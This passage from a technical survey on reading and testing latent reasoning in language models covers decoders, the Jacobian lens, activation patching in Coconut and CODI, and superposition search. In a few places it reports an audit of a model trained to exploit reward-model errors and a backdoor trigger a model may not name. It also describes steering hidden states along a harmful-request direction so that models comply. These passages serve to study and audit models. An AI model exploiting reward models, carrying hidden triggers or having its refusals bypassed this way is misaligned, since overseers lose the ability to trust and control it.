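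None of these controls guarantees that a particular sentence is right. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a mention of "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They could also check only claims about the text, because there is no comparable record of what the model was thinking.

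The question in an oracle's prompt can also lead it to make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. An autoencoder avoids this problem because it takes no question, which is one reason to prefer it when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

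An audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model shows how hard it can be to rule out the decoder's own knowledge as the source of a description. The model's training had included invented documents about an Oxford study of errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The autoencoder's descriptions of hidden states from generic prompts sometimes mentioned this study. Its own training text didn't mention the study, but it had started as a copy of the audited model, so it could have retained knowledge of the documents. Descriptions from an autoencoder at a later layer never mentioned reward models, only specific errors that the audited model exploited. This suggests that the hidden state had some influence, because both verbalizers should have had the same knowledge. Whether a description came from the hidden state or the decoder's own knowledge hardly matters for the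 audit, since either source reveals what the model had learned, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what one hidden state contains.

### Words that the model is ready to say

A decoder that can't reason has less opportunity to invent explanations. The Jacobian lens, introduced above as an alternative to the tuned lens, is a single matrix for each layer. It returns a list of words and not sentences, but it has produced the best evidence so far on how much of a hidden state words can capture. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues define the matrix for layer $\ell$ as

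$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix $J_{\ell}$ measures how a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ would change the last layer's states at that position and all later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. The lens then computes softmax($W\,N(J_{\ell}h)$), which is vocabulary projection with one extra matrix. Each row of $WJ_{\ell}$ is a direction that makes the model more likely to output a particular token, now or later. In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

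Gurnee and colleagues swapped these directions to test whether models use them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers for the sentence about the animal that spins webs. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each hidden state contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-hop questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

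Swapping the two animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the two answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction already included a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

Most of a hidden state lies outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. To test whether the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unstated middle entity without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Over 90 questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, although that part held only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they held the relevant J-space amounts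 fixed. For these questions, the answer depended mostly on the small part of the vector that the model could express as words.

Other tasks depend on information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track each line's length. But no numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When the prompt asks for the length of a line, numbers appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use a quantity without having it ready to output, and an uninformative word list from the lens is no evidence that the quantity is missing.

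This may be relevant to latent arithmetic. The lens found 21, 42 and 49 in that order when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But in another experiment, with different operations on countries, months, animals and number words, swaps of number words were the least reliable. Models may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match the number tokens.

The lens also works poorly for ideas that have no single-token name, and a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. A sentence decoder receives the whole hidden state and can name longer concepts and relations, but it may still miss information that the model can't put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that a model trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

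### SIM-CoT: a decoder that shapes the thoughts it reads

All the decoders above leave the model they read unchanged. SIM-CoT, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a decoder during training to change the latent thoughts themselves. Duraipandian and colleagues describe the problem it addresses: as the number of latent thoughts grows, training becomes unstable, and the thoughts can become so similar that they lose their distinct meanings. SIM-CoT therefore requires its decoder to write step $s_k$ from latent thought $h_k$, which adds a loss of the form

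$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_m \log p_{\text{dec}}(s_{k,m} \mid h_k,\, s_{k,<m})$$

The training signal passes through the decoder to the latent thought, and then to the weights that produced it. In the puzzle about Tom, the first thought now has an explicit target, "Tom is a terpus".

Decoding that sentence afterwards confirms only that training stored it, not that GPT-2 uses it to reach "lempus". The hidden state could hold a copy of the written step in some of its 768 numbers, where the decoder can find it, while the model computes the answer from the others. The loss would be just as low. The decoder's loss also trains the model to store the solution in the dataset, even if it would otherwise have used a different one, and a typical problem in GSM8k-Aug has several valid solutions.

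There is some evidence that SIM-CoT changes how latent thoughts develop and not just how readable they are. Duraipandian and colleagues compared GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI with and without it on GSM8K problems. They measured whether the change from one thought to the next was growing or shrinking:

$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\|h_{t+1} - h_t\|}{\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|}$$

A positive value means that the latest change was larger than the one before. Plain Coconut had a sharp positive peak at the third step, and the SIM-CoT version had none. In CODI the values were already negative, and SIM-CoT made them more negative.

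Duraipandian and colleagues interpret the peak as Coconut exploring several paths, which SIM-CoT replaces with a fixed sequence. The size of a change can't establish this, because large changes could also occur without any exploration. In the crossword problem above, for example, Coconut's lists switched between results and the numbers needed for the next calculation, which could produce such changes. The plain and SIM-CoT models also came from different groups' public releases, so other differences in training may have contributed. The comparison still suggests caution about using a SIM-CoT model to learn how plain Coconut reasons. It would be better to freeze a plain Coconut model and train only the decoder. The decoder would then be a probe that writes text, and like other probes, it would need to be compared with a copy trained on the question's hidden states.

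### Applying these decoders to latent thoughts

SIM-CoT's decoder works on latent thoughts that the model feeds back to itself. The experiments described here with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens used ordinary hidden states from models that process text as tokens. There are several obstacles to using these three methods on Coconut.

The first is size. Activation oracles and verbalizers start as copies of the model they read, and a copy of a model as small as GPT-2 would probably write poor explanations. A larger decoder would need to learn to map GPT-2's hidden states, which are 768 numbers each, to its own. It would also need training on latent thoughts, not only on hidden states from ordinary text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder usually still works after its target model is trained a little further, but teaching GPT-2 to take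 its own hidden states as input changes the model much more.

The Jacobian lens would need a different calculation for Coconut. In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's state affects later positions only through the chosen token, so at that layer the lens reduces to vocabulary projection. In Coconut, that state becomes the next input and can affect everything that follows. Measuring its influence through this loop would show which words a latent thought makes more likely after the closing marker, which projection alone can't show.

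Text inversion would be a serious risk with any of the sentence decoders, because ProsQA puzzles are short and a capable decoder could reconstruct one and solve it itself. The puzzles that GPT-2 gets wrong would therefore be the most informative. On these, a decoder that solves the puzzle itself would tend to describe the correct path, while one that reports GPT-2's reasoning should more often describe a path to the wrong answer.

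## Does the model use what the decoder finds?

A decoder can recover a number from a latent thought even when the model would have given the same answer without that thought. In the earlier team problem, 3 people recruit 5 more, and then every member recruits another 2, so the solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24. Suppose a decoder finds 16 in one of CODI's latent thoughts. To find out whether the model needs its latent thoughts, a researcher has to remove them and see whether it still answers 24. The researcher also has to change the 16 to, say, 12, and see whether the answer becomes 8 + 12 = 20, to find out whether the model uses the 16 as an intermediate result.

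None of these results guarantees the others. A model might need latent thoughts only because the extra positions allow more computation, in which case the content of the thoughts wouldn't matter. Or changing the 16 might change the answer even though the model could reach 24 by a different route without latent thoughts.

### Replacing one hidden state with another

Activation patching is the standard way to change what a hidden state contains. Liang and Pan describe the usual procedure, which for the team problem would go like this:

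1. In the clean run, the model reads the original problem, and the researcher saves its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a version with different numbers. If 4 people recruit 2 more and then 2 each, the results are 6, 12 and 18.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted version again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with the saved state from the same position in the clean run.
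4. The researcher checks whether the answer moves from the corrupted answer towards the clean one.

The prediction in step 4 depends on what the patch restores. If it restores only the 16, a model that adds its two stored results should answer 6 + 16 = 22. If only a return to 24 counts as success, this answer would be scored as a failure even though the patch worked.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), which studies arithmetic in GPT-2, patches in the opposite direction, putting a state from the corrupted run into a run on the original problem. This tests whether the model still gets the right answer without the original state, while the procedure above tests whether restoring that state is enough to bring the right answer back. If the model has stored 16 in two places, corrupting one copy may have no effect, but restoring one copy may still help.

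In Coconut and CODI, each latent thought becomes the next input, so patching the third thought also changes the later ones unless the researcher holds them fixed.

### Changing an intermediate result in CODI

The most direct evidence that a latent-reasoning model uses its decoded numbers comes from a patching study of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers wrote 20 templates like the team problem, each with two intermediate results, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. Vocabulary projection typically showed the first result (8) in the third latent thought and the second (16) in the fifth, even on problems the model got wrong.

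They then overwrote one latent thought at a time with an average taken over other prompts. Some averages came from prompts with the same intermediate results. For example, a prompt about 6 people who recruit 2 more and then 2 each also produces 8 and 16. Others came from prompts with different results. In the third and fifth positions, different-value averages clearly reduced accuracy, and same-value averages left it unchanged. In the other positions, neither kind affected accuracy. The same-value averages serve as a control, showing that the damage comes from the wrong number and not from replacing a vector.

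A drop in accuracy could still mean only that the wrong number disrupted the model. The researchers therefore replaced the fifth thought with an average vector for a specific second result and calculated the answer that this result should produce. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did with no patch or with a random vector in the same place. It still didn't give that answer very often, which isn't surprising because the question still contained the original numbers.

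To test how well the model could answer from its latent thoughts alone, the researchers removed the specific numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of each template. This preserved the form of the problem but not its values, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on normal prompts. Average latent thoughts from other prompts with the same intermediate results worked just as well, but averages from prompts with different results did not help. So almost everything in the latent thoughts that helped the model answer was the two intermediate results. Accuracy was still well under half its normal level, so the model probably also takes information from the question when it answers.

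The same researchers trained one model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. Because the three modes share weights, training on written solutions also improves the direct answers.

| Test set | Direct, % | Written reasoning, % | Latent thoughts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| MultiArith | 67.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

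The latent thoughts add 4.9 points on GSM8K, 15.6 on the simpler word problems in MultiArith, and nothing on questions about everyday knowledge. Shen and colleagues reported a gap of almost 25 points on GSM8K for GPT-2, but they compared CODI with a separate model trained without written solutions. The base models differ, so we can't attribute the whole drop in the GSM8K gap to the fairer baseline. Still, the smaller gap suggests that much of CODI's advantage could come from training on written steps, even though patching shows that the model uses its latent thoughts when it has them.

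Results for CODI on GPT-2 are similar. *Scratchpad Thinking* describes a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. Interfering with the numerical information did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the model had to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computation steps. The third and fifth thoughts in the Llama study are even-numbered if counted from zero, so both studies may have found the same pattern.

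However, the pattern alone reveals little about how CODI works. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* looked for it in GPT-2 models that lack parts of CODI's design. Coconut and a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning also alternated between steps, though not with the same strength or timing. A model with learned filler tokens in place of fed-back hidden states had intermediate results in its word lists more often than CODI did. The alternation therefore can't be attributed to CODI's training. This criticism applies to the word lists but not to the patching results, because those depend on what happened to the answer.

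### Stopping early and removing the thoughts

Patching a latent thought is less informative if the model would have given the same answer without any latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on GPT-2 by inserting the closing marker after zero to five latent thoughts and comparing each answer with the one after all six. In one problem, Baldur draws 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The model answered 85 after zero or one thought, 55 after two (the "first match" with its final answer), 165 after three, and 55 after four or more (the "stable match").

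On GSM8k-Aug, Coconut needed 69% of its latent thoughts to reach a stable match and CODI needed 54%, while a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning needed 99% of its steps. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent thoughts, while the model with written reasoning needed 98% of its steps on ProsQA and 47% on PrOntoQA. This result shows that Coconut doesn't have to search the graph in its latent thoughts, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that it might still do so when it has them.

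This seems to contradict Hao and colleagues, whose Coconut model did better on ProsQA with more thoughts. Without thoughts, their model wrote out the whole path, while a model that has spent most of its training in the last stage may go straight to the answer, which may explain the difference. One result in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* fits this explanation. Removing all six thoughts lowered ordinary Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA from 98.0% to 97.8%, but lowered the accuracy of a version that kept revisiting other stages of the curriculum from 96.0% to 91.8%.

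Another way to test whether thoughts are necessary is to train a model without them. Hao and colleagues did this with several GPT-2 models, whose accuracy (%) is shown below. The ProsQA figures for the three curriculum models appeared above, and the results on the other two datasets show how much the answer depends on the task.

| Training | ProsQA | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 76.7 | 93.8 | 16.5 |
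| Curriculum, with nothing in place of removed steps | 95.5 | 99.9 | 21.6 |
| Curriculum, with filler tokens | 96.6 | 100.0 | 24.1 |
| Curriculum, with latent thoughts (Coconut) | 97.0 | 99.8 | 34.1 |
| Latent thoughts without the curriculum | 76.1 | 52.4 | 14.4 |

On the logic puzzles, the curriculum accounts for nearly all the improvement. On GSM8K, it adds 5.1 points by itself, filler tokens add another 2.5, and feeding back hidden states adds 10 more. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not limit performance on the puzzles, whereas arithmetic word problems need more of it.

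Even the 10-point gain on GSM8K depends on which method Coconut is compared with. iCoT, an earlier method, also removes written steps without adding latent thoughts, but does so one token at a time. Hao and colleagues cite a score of 30.0% for it, only 4.1 points below Coconut. A better training schedule can apparently provide a good part of the latent thoughts' benefit.

Removing thoughts from a finished model gives much larger effects, as these figures from *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* show:

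| GPT-2 model, arithmetic | With thoughts, % | Thoughts removed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Without its thoughts, Coconut scores 7.7%, below the 21.6% that Hao and colleagues got by training without thoughts and the 16.5% they got by training on answers alone. A model trained with six thoughts does badly without them, but that doesn't mean the problems require them. The mixed-stage model improved without its thoughts, though it may have reverted to the written reasoning of stage 0, which scored 41.9% in the same study.

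### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models by giving them latent thoughts from other questions. They used Coconut's method to train four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, then asked them multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning between questions.

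| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after swap, % | Latent thoughts: accuracy before and after swap, % | Answers changed by latent swap, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts act as placeholders and that the base model reaches its answers without relying on them. The table supports this for MMLU. However, they had trained the models' latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, a task that GPT-2 can do without latent thoughts. That training didn't require the thoughts to carry information about MMLU subjects such as law or chemistry. The experiment shows that latent thoughts don't automatically become useful on a new task, but it can't show whether models use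 them on a task they were trained to use them for.

Swapping written reasoning may also have a large effect because the models copy its conclusion rather than follow its steps. MMLU questions have four options, and written reasoning often points to one of them. A model that copied the option from another question's reasoning would be right about 25% of the time and would change its answer about 75% of the time. Llama 2 and Falcon come close to this, with accuracies of 25.3% and 23.7% and changed answers on 73.1% and 74.9% of questions.

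Accuracy also understates the effect of the latent swap. Llama 3 8B changed 17.9% of its answers, but its accuracy hardly moved because about as many answers became right as became wrong. The thoughts therefore had some influence on the answers, but didn't make them more accurate overall.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used probes to find a direction associated with harmful requests, then shifted hidden states along it to try to make the models comply. On Llama 3 8B, this worked for 50% of requests when applied to the written reasoning and 5% when applied to the latent thoughts. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%. The comparison is uneven because the models had only five latent thoughts, while a written explanation usually has many more tokens to change.

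### A chess model that keeps writing

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tried several kinds of replacement on one model, which makes it easier to see how much the choice of intervention matters. The model was Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on about 12,000 chess positions, each with a five-section explanation followed by a move. Kshirsagar substituted four latent thoughts for the first two sections, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and good moves. The table shows the percentage of legal moves on 100 test positions.

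| Content of the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought, repeated | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching magnitude | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with random vectors did no harm, although random vectors contain no more information about the board than zeros do. The collapse with zeros therefore doesn't show that the model needs its thoughts to play. It probably happened because a vector of exact zeros never occurs in training. Removing the thought positions lowered the trained model's score by only one point here, but Kshirsagar found a small, statistically significant drop with 1,000 test positions.

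The thoughts were nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. That figure doesn't rule out board-specific information, because two vectors such as (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a similarity of 0.995 even though their second numbers have opposite signs. The substitution result is stronger evidence, because replacing every thought with an average removes all such differences, and the model still produced just as many legal moves. The Jacobian lens also recovered nothing about the board from the thoughts, although it recovered the next piece about 94% of the time from the model's written analysis.

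Kshirsagar argues that latent reasoning improved the model by changing its weights during training, not by giving it a scratchpad. The thoughts may also not have mattered because the model still wrote three sections of analysis between its four latent thoughts and its move, and it could redo any useful work there. A model that has to answer immediately after its last thought couldn't do this. All the results come from one training run, and making legal moves is a modest goal. The model chose the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best only about 10% of the time throughout.

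Kshirsagar compares these results with Switch, a latent-reasoning method built on Qwen3-8B and tested on mathematics. Zeroing Switch's latent state lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19 points, and substituting a random vector of matching magnitude lowered it by 9.5. The three interventions rank in the same order as in chess, but the Switch researchers concluded that the latent steps are necessary. Part of the difference could come from their testing only problems that the model had solved using latent steps, so that any change in correctness had to be a loss. If Zhang and colleagues had done the same with Llama 3 8B, the latent swap could have appeared to reduce accuracy by up to about 15 points, instead of not at all.

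### Why the experiments disagree

Whether the model needs the loop depends largely on the task. In ProsQA, the answer is one of two names in the question, and after the curriculum GPT-2 can choose correctly in a single pass through its layers. In an arithmetic problem, the answer usually isn't in the question, and each calculation may depend on an earlier result. But even arithmetic doesn't always need the loop. In Liang and Pan's two-step problems, the model finished the first calculation before it produced a latent thought to feed back.

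Model size probably matters too, because a larger model can do more of the calculation while it reads the question. The Llama model in the CODI study could partly work out both the intermediate results and the final answer at that stage. This leaves less for the latent thoughts to add and makes a patch less effective, since the model has another source for the original answer.

Training determines what information the latent thoughts need to contain. Aligning CODI with its teacher encourages it to store intermediate results. The chess model could do the work in its written sections, and the MMLU models did not need to store anything about the question. A result for one combination of task, training and model is therefore weak evidence about another.

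### What a failed intervention leaves open

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* used patching to compare tasks on GPT-2. It paired each problem with a partner that has a different answer, ran the model on the partner, and restored selected hidden states from the original. The measure of success was the "indirect effect":

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

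Each KL divergence measures how far the model's output is from its output on the original problem, averaged over the words of the answer. If the corrupted output has a divergence of 2 and the patched output 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means the patch did nothing.

On ProsQA, restoring the latent thoughts had almost no effect, while restoring the question's hidden states brought back most of the original output. This makes it unlikely that the thoughts contain the answer's name in a form the model can use. They could still contain something like "choose the first of the two categories". The first category has a different name in the partner puzzle, so a model that followed this instruction would produce the wrong word, and the patch would appear to fail. A better test would keep the two names and change only the arrows that decide between them.

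The paper then tested whether the thoughts on ProsQA can affect the answer. It identified the few directions in which small changes to a latent thought affected the loss most, and multiplied the thought's component in those directions by a factor between 0 and 100. A factor of 0, which erases the component, did not reduce accuracy. Large factors changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than the same factors applied in random directions. The paper concludes that models use latent thoughts to varying degrees and that "used" and "unused" are too crude as categories. That is fair as a warning about null results, but multiplying part of a vector by 50 or 100 creates an input that the model would never produce itself. The test shows that later computation can respond to these directions, but does not establish that it does so in an ordinary run. The arithmetic result is more convincing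 because erasing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy, while erasing random ones did not.

Changing one thought at a time can also miss information the model uses, because other thoughts may hold copies of it. In Liang and Pan's two-step problems, for example, the running total was readable in all six thoughts, so corrupting one might change the output little even if the model uses the total. Patching several thoughts together reduces this risk. On arithmetic, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found only small effects from restoring single thoughts, but restoring all six together recovered more of the original output in Coconut and CODI than restoring the entire question did.

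## Can one latent thought hold several candidates at once?

When Hao and colleagues made Coconut continue in words, it often spread its probability over several candidates. They took this as a sign that one latent thought can keep several paths open, a property that later papers call superposition. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, treats superposition as demonstrated, while *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) calls it a hypothesis. Some of the disagreement is probably due to "superposition" being used for several things.

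### Uncertainty, storage and search

Suppose vocabulary projection gives terpus and fompus equal probabilities in the first latent thought of the puzzle about Tom.

A latent thought can produce a spread-out distribution without storing any candidates, so the spread may only reflect the model's uncertainty. In the two-number example, the vector (0, 0) contains nothing about the puzzle. It makes all three scores zero, so softmax gives terpus, fompus and Tom a probability of one third each.

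The thought may instead store both names. The vector (3, 3) gives terpus and fompus a probability of almost 0.5 each. Each name has its own direction, so a researcher could delete fompus and keep terpus by setting the second number to zero. But even if the thought stores both names, the model may not use both.

In a parallel search, the model stores several candidates and extends each one at the next step. The second thought would then contain brimpus, which follows terpus, and yerpus, which follows fompus. Activation patching could test this. Deleting terpus from the first thought should remove brimpus from the second but leave yerpus. A model that is only uncertain between the candidates, or only stores them, wouldn't necessarily show this result, and its latent reasoning wouldn't be a breadth-first search.

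### Carrying a set of nodes in one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* proves that a transformer with only two layers can search in this way. The proof specifies weights that solve any graph up to a given size. The prompt lists the arrows, each as a source node, a target node and a marker that ends the arrow. After the arrows come the two possible answers and the starting node, or root. Every node is a single token $v$ with an embedding $u_v$, and the embeddings are at right angles to each other, so adding them together doesn't mix them up. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ arrows of the root, the thought after $c$ steps is

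$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

This vector is an equally weighted sum of all the nodes reached so far, scaled to length one. The model produces the next thought as follows:

1. In the first layer, the marker at the end of each arrow copies the names of the arrow's source and target into separate parts of its own hidden state.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow whose source is in $V_c$. The inner product between the thought and the source's embedding is positive for these arrows and zero for the others.
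3. Attention adds the targets of those arrows to the thought.
4. A small network deletes any node whose weight is below a threshold, since attention always lets in a little noise, and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

Here is a puzzle with five nodes: Tom is a terpus. Tom is a fompus. Every terpus is a lempus. Every scrompus is a fompus. Is Tom a lempus or a scrompus? The weights develop like this:

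| | Tom | terpus | fompus | lempus | scrompus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After thought 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| After thought 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start only the two arrows from Tom match the thought, so terpus and fompus join the sum. At the next step the arrow from terpus also matches and adds lempus. The arrow from scrompus never matches, because nothing reachable leads to scrompus. At the end, the answer marker compares the weights of the two options and picks lempus, which has a weight of 0.5, while the other option has a weight of 0.

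The dead end fompus has the same weight as lempus after the second thought. The vector records which nodes Tom can reach but not which are useful, and only the final comparison with the question selects an answer.

The construction needs a separate direction for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but its hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so it could only approximate this, using directions nearly at right angles to each other. The invented names in the original ProsQA also take several tokens each, so GPT-2 would first have to combine each name's tokens into a single vector.

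### How many steps the construction saves

The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, the largest number of arrows on a shortest path between any two connected nodes. The diameter is 2 in the five-node puzzle and is always smaller than the number of nodes, $n$. The best known method for a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes its reasoning needs on the order of $n^2$ steps. An average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, so $n^2$ is 529.

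This comparison overstates what anyone has proved. Written reasoning can solve the problem in $n^2$ steps, but fewer might be enough, and *Reasoning by Superposition* leaves a lower bound to future work. A written list of every node reachable from the root would have at most 23 entries. If the model could pick the right branch each time, it would need to write only 3.8 steps on average, the same as the written solutions. Any saving would come from not writing out the branches that a model explores by mistake or has to revisit.

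*Beyond the Black Box* cites 2025 work in which Xu and Sato found that latent thoughts are more efficient for parallel computation, but written reasoning is better on tasks where a model has to approximate a solution by random sampling.

Extra layers can also replace latent thoughts. *Reasoning by Superposition* cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve reachability if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. A 12-layer model may therefore not need latent thoughts on graphs as small as those in ProsQA, even if a two-layer model does.

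### What trained two-layer models do

The researchers tested whether training produces this solution by training a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps, giving each node its own token. The model was almost always right with Coconut and scored about 75% with written reasoning. A 12-layer version scored 83% with written reasoning.

They then measured each new thought's attention to different arrows, summed over the attention heads. "Frontier" arrows start from nodes the search has just reached, and the last column covers the frontier arrows on the path to the answer.

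| Thought being produced | Unreachable source | Reachable source | Frontier | Frontier, on solution path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 2.23 |

This is better evidence of search than a list of stored names, because it shows the model looking up what follows from several nodes at once. However, the search is less even than the expansion in the proof. By the fourth thought, an arrow on the solution path gets almost four times the average for the frontier.

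The researchers suspected that the preference came from always training on the best path. They trained another model whose target at each stage was a random frontier node. It was about as accurate and distributed its thoughts over the nodes similarly, so training on the best path can't be the whole explanation. The numbering of the nodes could also contribute. A follow-up study shuffled the numbers to avoid biased predictions, which suggests that the original numbering may have contained clues. Neither study deleted a node from a thought to see whether its descendants disappeared from the next thought.

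### How training on one path can produce a superposition

Each training puzzle comes with one written solution, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep other paths. In the follow-up study, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, trace this to a single number, $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start from nodes it contains. If node $v$ has weight $\lambda_v$ in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

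$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

The first term carries over what the thought already contains. The second gives some weight to every node one arrow further on if $\mu$ is positive, and adds nothing if $\mu$ is zero.

A large $\mu$ has a cost, which appears when several explored nodes lead to the same place. Suppose all the explored nodes have a weight of 1, two of them lead to yerpus and only one leads to brimpus. The new scores are $2\mu$ and $\mu$, so softmax makes yerpus $e^{\mu}$ times as probable as brimpus. That is 2.7 times for $\mu = 1$ and 148 times for $\mu = 5$. If the written solution goes through brimpus, training penalizes this confidence. Zhu and colleagues show that during training $\mu$ changes at a rate proportional to

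$$d^{*} - F(\mu)$$

Here $d^{*}$ is the number of arrows from explored nodes into the next node of the written solution, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the solution's next node has fewer such arrows than some other node, $\mu$ settles at a finite value and the candidates keep comparable weights. If it has the most, or ties for the most, $\mu$ grows without limit, as it also does under a loss that accepts any reachable node.

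So the model stores several candidates because it can't predict which one the written solution will follow. It computes the next thought from everything it has stored, so storing several candidates leads it to search among them.

The theory assumes much of this mechanism. It takes as given that the first layer copies the arrows, that the previous thought is an even sum of the reachable nodes, and that attention can learn only how strongly to match a node with its own outgoing arrows. The theory explains how strong the matching becomes, but not why a network with millions of free weights would learn it.

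In a two-layer GPT-2-style model that reached 96.2% on the test set, the attention scores for frontier arrows rose to about 60 above the others and levelled off. The theory presumably doesn't explain this plateau, although Zhu and colleagues say that the two match. They measured it for the first thought, when the root is the only explored node. Each of the root's neighbours then has exactly one arrow from an explored node, so the neighbours all tie for the most such arrows, and by the theorem $\mu$ should keep growing. A large $\mu$ would also do no harm there, since tied candidates get equal weights however large $\mu$ is.

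The same experiment produced a more persuasive result. By the second stage of training, the model had never had to produce more than two thoughts, but it already favoured the correct frontier arrows for a third and fourth. It seems to have learned a repeatable expansion step, which a search procedure requires.

### Mixtures of word embeddings in large models

Soft Thinking, described earlier, creates a superposition without any training, by feeding back a probability-weighted mixture of word embeddings:

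$$\tilde{e} = \sum_v p(v)\, e(v)$$

With probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 in the two-number example, the next input is (0.71, 0.27), while ordinary decoding would feed back (1, 0) for terpus. The input contains both candidates, but what the model does with them is an open question.

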